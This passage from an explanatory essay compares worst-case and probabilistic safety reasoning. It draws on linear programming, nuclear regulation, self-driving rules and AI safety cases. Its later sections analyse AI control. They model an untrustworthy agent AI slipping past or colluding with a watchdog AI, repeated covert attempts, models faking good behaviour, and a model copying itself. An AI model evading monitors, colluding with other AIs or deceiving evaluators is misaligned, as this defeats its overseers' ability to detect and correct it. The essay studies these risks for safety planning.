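| Nine companies use the cheaper method | 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.9 | 18% |
| A rule makes all ten use the strict method | 1 − 0.999¹⁰ | 1% |

The cheaper method is much better if companies choose for themselves, even though using it is ten times as dangerous as using the strict method. The last row, however, supports making the strict method compulsory, so that no company gains by avoiding it. Competition is therefore an argument against expensive safety methods only if companies can opt out of them.

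Irving sees the same difficulty with slowing down. 80,000 Hours asked him when the right time would be, and he answered "now", adding that a careful analysis would put it some way in the past. But he thought it would be hard for a company or government to slow down alone. He said it might take the agreement of fewer than ten people, but no one has managed to bring that many together.

### When an irreversible loss outweighs the cost

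Defenders of worst-case planning reply that all these costs are small beside the loss of everything. If a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a loss L by Δ, it is worth its cost when

c < Δ × L

Suppose a safeguard adds $1 billion a year to the cost of running an AI service, and the disaster it guards against would do $10 trillion of damage. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than one in 10,000. A screening system that adds 1% to the computing bill probably passes this test.

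The reply fails if Δ is close to zero, however large L is. A filter that attackers can easily get around, or a proof about a threat that never arises, reduces risk by almost nothing. Treating L as infinite doesn't help, because it would justify any sacrifice for any reduction in risk, which is close to what Harsanyi found absurd in maximin.

The reply can also hide how small losses of usefulness add up. Shlegeris imagined a hundred unlikely scenarios, each of which might deserve an easy precaution. If every precaution reduced a system's usefulness by 1%, together they would leave about 37% of it. Each precaution has to be justified by the risk it removes, because the benefit of avoiding the same catastrophe can't be counted again for each one.

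Refusing can also do irreversible harm. The hospital that never got its update could lose its patients' records, and people can die during a delay. In such cases L is large on both sides, so a defender of caution also has to compare probabilities.

The reply works best when the losses from caution are reversible and the harm is not. Suiche, who had complained about Fable's filters, nevertheless told TechCrunch that a company releasing such a model is better off starting with very strict limits and relaxing them than accidentally letting dangerous requests through. A researcher the filter wrongly blocks can return once the company loosens it, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. This holds only if the researcher is willing to wait. If the filter drives people to a rival model with no safeguards, loosening it later may not bring them back.

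## Can one safety argument combine worst-case and average-case assumptions?

When it is impractical to assume the worst about everything, a developer can assume it about part of the problem and rely on probabilities for the rest. Most working safety arguments do this in some form, but it is hard to decide which parts need the worst-case assumption.

### A worst case with a little noise

Computer scientists met this difficulty in *linear programming*, maximising a quantity such as profit within limits such as the labour and materials available. The possible plans form a many-sided solid called a polyhedron, and if a best plan exists, there is one at a corner. In 1947 George Dantzig introduced the *simplex method*, which moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes.

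In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes to solve a linear program grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a distorted cube on which one version of the method visits every corner, and in 50 dimensions a cube has about 10^15 corners. The average number of steps over random problems is much lower, but real problems don't resemble random ones.

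Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, put a measure between the two. An adversary picks any input x, and then random noise g, scaled by σ, changes it slightly. If T(x) is the running time on an input of standard size,

- worst case = max over x of T(x)
- average case = E_x[T(x)]
- smoothed case = max over x of E_g[T(x + σg)]

As the noise level σ shrinks to zero, the smoothed case becomes the worst case. When σ is very large, the adversary's choice has almost no effect and only the average matters. Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time that is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ.

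Suppose a program takes a number between 0 and 1 as input. It runs in one second, except on a stretch of inputs one billionth long, where it takes a million seconds. The worst case is a million seconds and the average is 1.001. If noise moves the input by up to 0.001 either way, an adversary who aims at the slow stretch hits it once in two million tries, so the smoothed time is 1.5 seconds. But if the slow stretch were 0.002 long, the adversary could aim at its middle and hit it every time.

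Smoothed analysis adds small random noise to inputs chosen by an adversary, so it discounts isolated failures but not clusters of them. This is reasonable only if the noise is real and the adversary can't control it. Somebody attacking a chatbot can type the exact prompt that makes it fail. A defender can add the noise instead, as randomised smoothing does for images, but the noise has to be weak enough to leave the content recognisable.

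The assumption of random noise is questionable even for the simplex method. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out that in most real problems fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are nonzero, whereas random noise makes all of them nonzero. The theory's guarantees also improve as noise increases, yet software manuals tell users to enter their figures as precisely as possible. In one real problem, independent changes of 0.1% to the figures in a constraint made the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

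Bach and colleagues recommend first studying the software and its typical inputs, choosing assumptions that match them, and only then proving a bound. This advice also suits AI safety, where a researcher might be tempted to choose a distribution because it makes the proof easy.

### What the failure of the Hirsch conjecture changed

The slow examples from 1972 onwards defeated particular rules for choosing the next corner, so a better rule might still have made the simplex method fast in the worst case. That would have required the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture* to be true, meaning that the shortest route between any two corners needs at most a polynomial number of edges. OpenAI released a disproof on November 24, 2026. On some polyhedra even the shortest route is too long, so no rule can make the simplex method, which moves along edges, fast in the worst case. Kalai, who led an online collaboration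 in 2010 that tried to settle the question, welcomed the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

This matters little to people who use the method. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Engineers also design real software to add noise that shifts the limits of a problem slightly, so the software doesn't keep to the exact corners. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, which Huiberts co-wrote, had already proved that such shifts give a polynomial expected running time, under assumptions taken from how the software works.

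OpenAI also released a different linear programming algorithm with a stronger worst-case guarantee than any before it. An algorithm with a polynomial worst case has existed since 1979, but Spielman and Teng note that it never competed with the simplex method in practice. Anyone choosing by worst-case guarantee alone in 1979 would have picked the slower algorithm. The interior-point method, introduced in 1984, also has a polynomial worst case, and versions of it sometimes beat the simplex method in practice.

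### Accidents that a reactor must survive

Nuclear regulators use probabilities to decide where worst-case reasoning applies. A *design-basis accident* is one of a fixed list of accidents that a plant has to withstand, such as a sudden, complete break in its largest cooling pipe. However unlikely a listed accident is, the designer must assume unfavourable conditions, including the simultaneous failure of a safety component, and show that the reactor stays under control.

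Likelihood does affect what goes on the list. British guidance generally lets designers leave out equipment faults that they expect less often than once in 100,000 years and natural hazards that they expect less often than once in 10,000 years.

Regulators pair the list with *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts trace the sequences of faults and human errors that could damage the reactor's core, multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add the results. If a pump fails once in ten years, its backup fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and the operators fail to correct the problem once in 100, that sequence contributes one accident in a million years. The method can reveal dangerous sequences of ordinary faults. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening, although no large pipe had broken.

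Both methods fail if people misjudge what can happen. The Fukushima Daiichi plant had defences against a tsunami of about 6 metres, but in 2011 one of about 14 metres flooded it and cut off backup power to several reactors at once.

### Reasonable mistakes by other drivers

A self-driving car can't guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a car hemmed in by traffic can't avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore set a narrower goal. Under their *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), the car must never cause an accident and must allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. The researchers developed RSS at the company Mobileye from the legal idea of a duty of care.

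The rule for following another car shows how it works. The car behind has speed v_r and reaction time ρ, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a until it reacts, then brakes at only b_min. The car in front has speed v_f and may brake as hard as b_max. The gap must be at least

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. RSS assumes the car in front may brake as hard as b_max but no harder, so the gap must be about 40 metres. If the rule also had to cover a car in front that stopped instantly, the last term would vanish and the gap would grow to about 65 metres.

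*Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, gives a computer-checked proof of this part of RSS, showing that cars obeying the model don't collide along the direction of travel. The proof can't determine which values of b_max are reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such numbers to discussions with regulators, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

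Drawing such a line is harder for AI. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, and the results will be similar next year. Nobody has a comparable limit on what a new model can do or what people will ask of it. A model looking for gaps in its supervision could also choose an action because it is missing from the list of foreseeable actions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that it remains unclear which hazards a developer of advanced AI should have to consider, or who should decide.

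### Making assumptions about only one part

RSS also treats parts of the car differently, using proofs for the planning software and tests on recorded data for the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one death in a billion hours of driving. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They say their approach needs only about 100,000 hours of data.

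Much of the reduction in testing comes from using redundant sensors. If each of two sensor systems misses something dangerous in one hour out of 32,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Without independence, testing each system separately wouldn't justify that figure.

Statisticians use the term *partial specification* for a model that states a few relationships and leaves everything else open. Steinhardt and Liang (2016) use this approach in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* to estimate how often a model is wrong on new, unlabelled data. They assume that the data contain three sources of evidence that are independent once the right answer is fixed, but they don't assume that the new data resemble the training data. Steinhardt later called partial specification too brittle in practice.

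A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges decide whether answers are harmful, each judge is right more than half the time, and each errs equally often in both directions. Let A_ij be how often judges i and j agree, and let c_ij = 2A_ij − 1. The accuracy of judge 1 is then

½ (1 + √(c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃))

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, we can calculate that judge 1 is right 90% of the time without knowing any of the right answers. Two judges would not be enough, because a good judge and a poor one can agree exactly as often as two middling ones.

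The guarantee assumes the worst about the data, so it holds however strange the new answers are, but it still relies on one assumption, that the judges' errors stay independent. If 10% of the answers fool all three judges, who otherwise perform as before, Judge 1's true accuracy drops to 81%. The formula still gives about 90%, because it counts the judges' shared mistakes as evidence that they are right.

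### Layers that fail together

The same assumption supports *defence in depth*, in which several safeguards each have a chance to stop a failure. If three layers each fail 1% of the time, independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But suppose there is also a common cause, perhaps a kind of deception that none of them can detect, which defeats all three with probability 0.5%. The chance of total failure becomes

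0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.5%

which is about 5,000 times higher. Making each layer ten times as reliable against ordinary faults would barely change it. Adding a fourth layer that fails 10% of the time, but independently of the common cause, would cut it to 0.05%.

If three safety layers each fail 1% of the time, a developer who knows nothing about how their failures are related can still claim that the risk of all three failing together is at most 1%, because they can't all fail together more often than any one of them fails. This claim combines an average-case failure rate for each layer with a worst-case assumption about how the failures are related. Claiming a lower risk, down to the one in a million that would follow if the failures were independent, requires evidence about shared causes.

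Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such causes by comparing seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes. The techniques include *weak-to-strong training*, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, and *representation engineering*, in which researchers alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Another is *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, which then learn from the combined results. The table shows whether Dung and Mai judged each technique vulnerable.

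| Technique | High cost deters use | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
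| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

(*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code.)

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods have almost the same weaknesses, so using all three gives much less protection than using three techniques with different weaknesses. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one weakness in the table, dangerous generalisation. But that weakness affects every technique except Scientist AI, and a single shared cause of failure is enough to undo the benefit of extra layers.

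These verdicts are judgements, not measurements, and some are questionable. The table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the accompanying text says that the AI systems used in it may be prone to both. A "yes" means only that a technique might fail under some condition, not that two techniques would fail on the same occasion. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it is more useful as a list of dependencies to test than as an estimate of risk.

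On The Cognitive Revolution, Irving gave a reason to expect safeguards to share failures even when they start out quite different. Developers train away the bad behaviour they notice, which leaves the behaviour that all of their detection methods miss.

Suppose a model has 1,000 faults and each of three detectors independently finds 90% of them. About one fault escapes all three. After the developers fix everything the detectors found, only that fault remains, and the detectors would find nothing if run again. Their errors were independent across the original faults, but the repairs left only a fault that all three miss.

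The interviewer doubted that many defences would fail at the same time, because AI abilities are uneven. Irving replied that the best Go players also have uneven abilities, which matter when they play each other. But they beat him, a decent amateur, every time, even when he starts with a nine-stone advantage. If a model becomes capable enough, that capability could cause every layer of defence to fail. Irving thinks monitoring, honesty training and other practical methods now in use could all fail for the same underlying reason, and he doesn't expect them to provide more than a couple of nines of reliability. He gave no probability for such a failure.

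### Probabilities for trust and the worst case for betrayal

Safety cases for advanced AI can build these dependencies into the calculation. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument: that a system is incapable of catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Their example of a control argument has one AI acting as an agent and another as a watchdog that filters its actions. Developers first estimate the probability that each combination of models will misbehave. They then assume that the misbehaving models, and any malicious users, follow the best strategy available to them. If S is the set of misbehaving models, this gives

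risk = sum over S of P(S) × (highest chance of catastrophe that S can achieve)

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of being untrustworthy and the watchdog a 1% chance, independently. An untrustworthy agent can get past a trustworthy watchdog 1% of the time during the whole deployment, and always succeeds if the watchdog helps. An untrustworthy watchdog can do nothing alone. The risk is then

0.0495 × 0.01 + 0.0005 × 1 ≈ 0.1%

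This risk is close to the threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. But the two models might share the same training, so that the watchdog is untrustworthy only when the agent is. The chance that both are untrustworthy would then rise from 0.05% to 1%, and the risk would rise to about 1.04%. Worst-case testing of the agent can't reveal this difference, because the difference comes from how likely both models are to be untrustworthy, not from the agent's skill.

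A safety argument must also account for a model making repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of discovery, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the developers shut everything down after the first discovery, the chance that an attempt succeeds before then is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A model that learns from unnoticed attempts could do better, so Clymer and colleagues suggest letting it practise before measuring its success rate. They also warn that many copies could act at once, before anybody can respond to the first.

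The probabilities that the models are trustworthy are the weakest figures in the calculation. Clymer and colleagues think that showing a model isn't faking good behaviour will probably require fundamental research advances. A developer could avoid estimating these probabilities by assuming that both models are hostile, but then this watchdog would provide no protection. The debate safety case described earlier faces the same choice, because it assumes the worst about each error but relies on training to keep errors rare.

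### The critique from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* accepts that safety cases could help with advanced AI but objects to how AI researchers write them. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. Safety cases for AI mostly justify releasing a model that developers have already built. The paper compares this with aviation, where the case for an aircraft rests on design decisions made to prevent harm, not only on tests in which it didn't crash.

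This criticism applies to the mixed calculation above. If the agent and the watchdog share a flaw from early training, developers who start the safety case at release can at best try to detect it. If they had started earlier, they could have required separate training data or a different kind of watchdog. They would still need evidence that such differences make the failures independent, but by release the easiest time to introduce those differences has passed.

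The paper also questions a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that outside experts write a "risk case" against each safety case, as if the system were on trial. Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That rejection is a reason to examine the proposal more closely, but developers can still overlook dangers in their own systems, which is the problem the proposal addresses.

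For the risks that remain, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer keeps reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This weights the comparison towards safety without treating extinction as infinitely bad. But somebody still has to estimate the improvement, and according to the paper, many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for advanced AI.

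The paper's example shows how easily layers can share a weakness. To limit a model's help with weapons of mass destruction, the paper suggests training on human feedback and then adding *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Both methods depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new requests, so one kind of unfamiliar request might defeat both.

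### Thresholds, margins and who sets them

AI companies' frameworks mostly use tests to decide when to apply stricter assumptions. Clymer and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which promised specific protections for a model's weights if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. The safety argument relies on the model's inability to do this until tests show that it can, and then the company has to prepare for attempts to steal the weights and for the model's own actions. If the tests underestimate the model's abilities, the company will add the protections too late.

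*Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares such thresholds, including Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", to the safety levels used in other industries. Published standards usually define those levels, whereas AI companies set their own thresholds under voluntary commitments.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, tries to allow for errors in testing. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to define measurable tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must also leave a safety margin, because testing may not reveal all of a model's abilities and people may get around its safeguards. The Code sets no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Developers propose the tiers and justify the margin themselves, so the company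 that wants to release a model is also the first to judge which failures are foreseeable.
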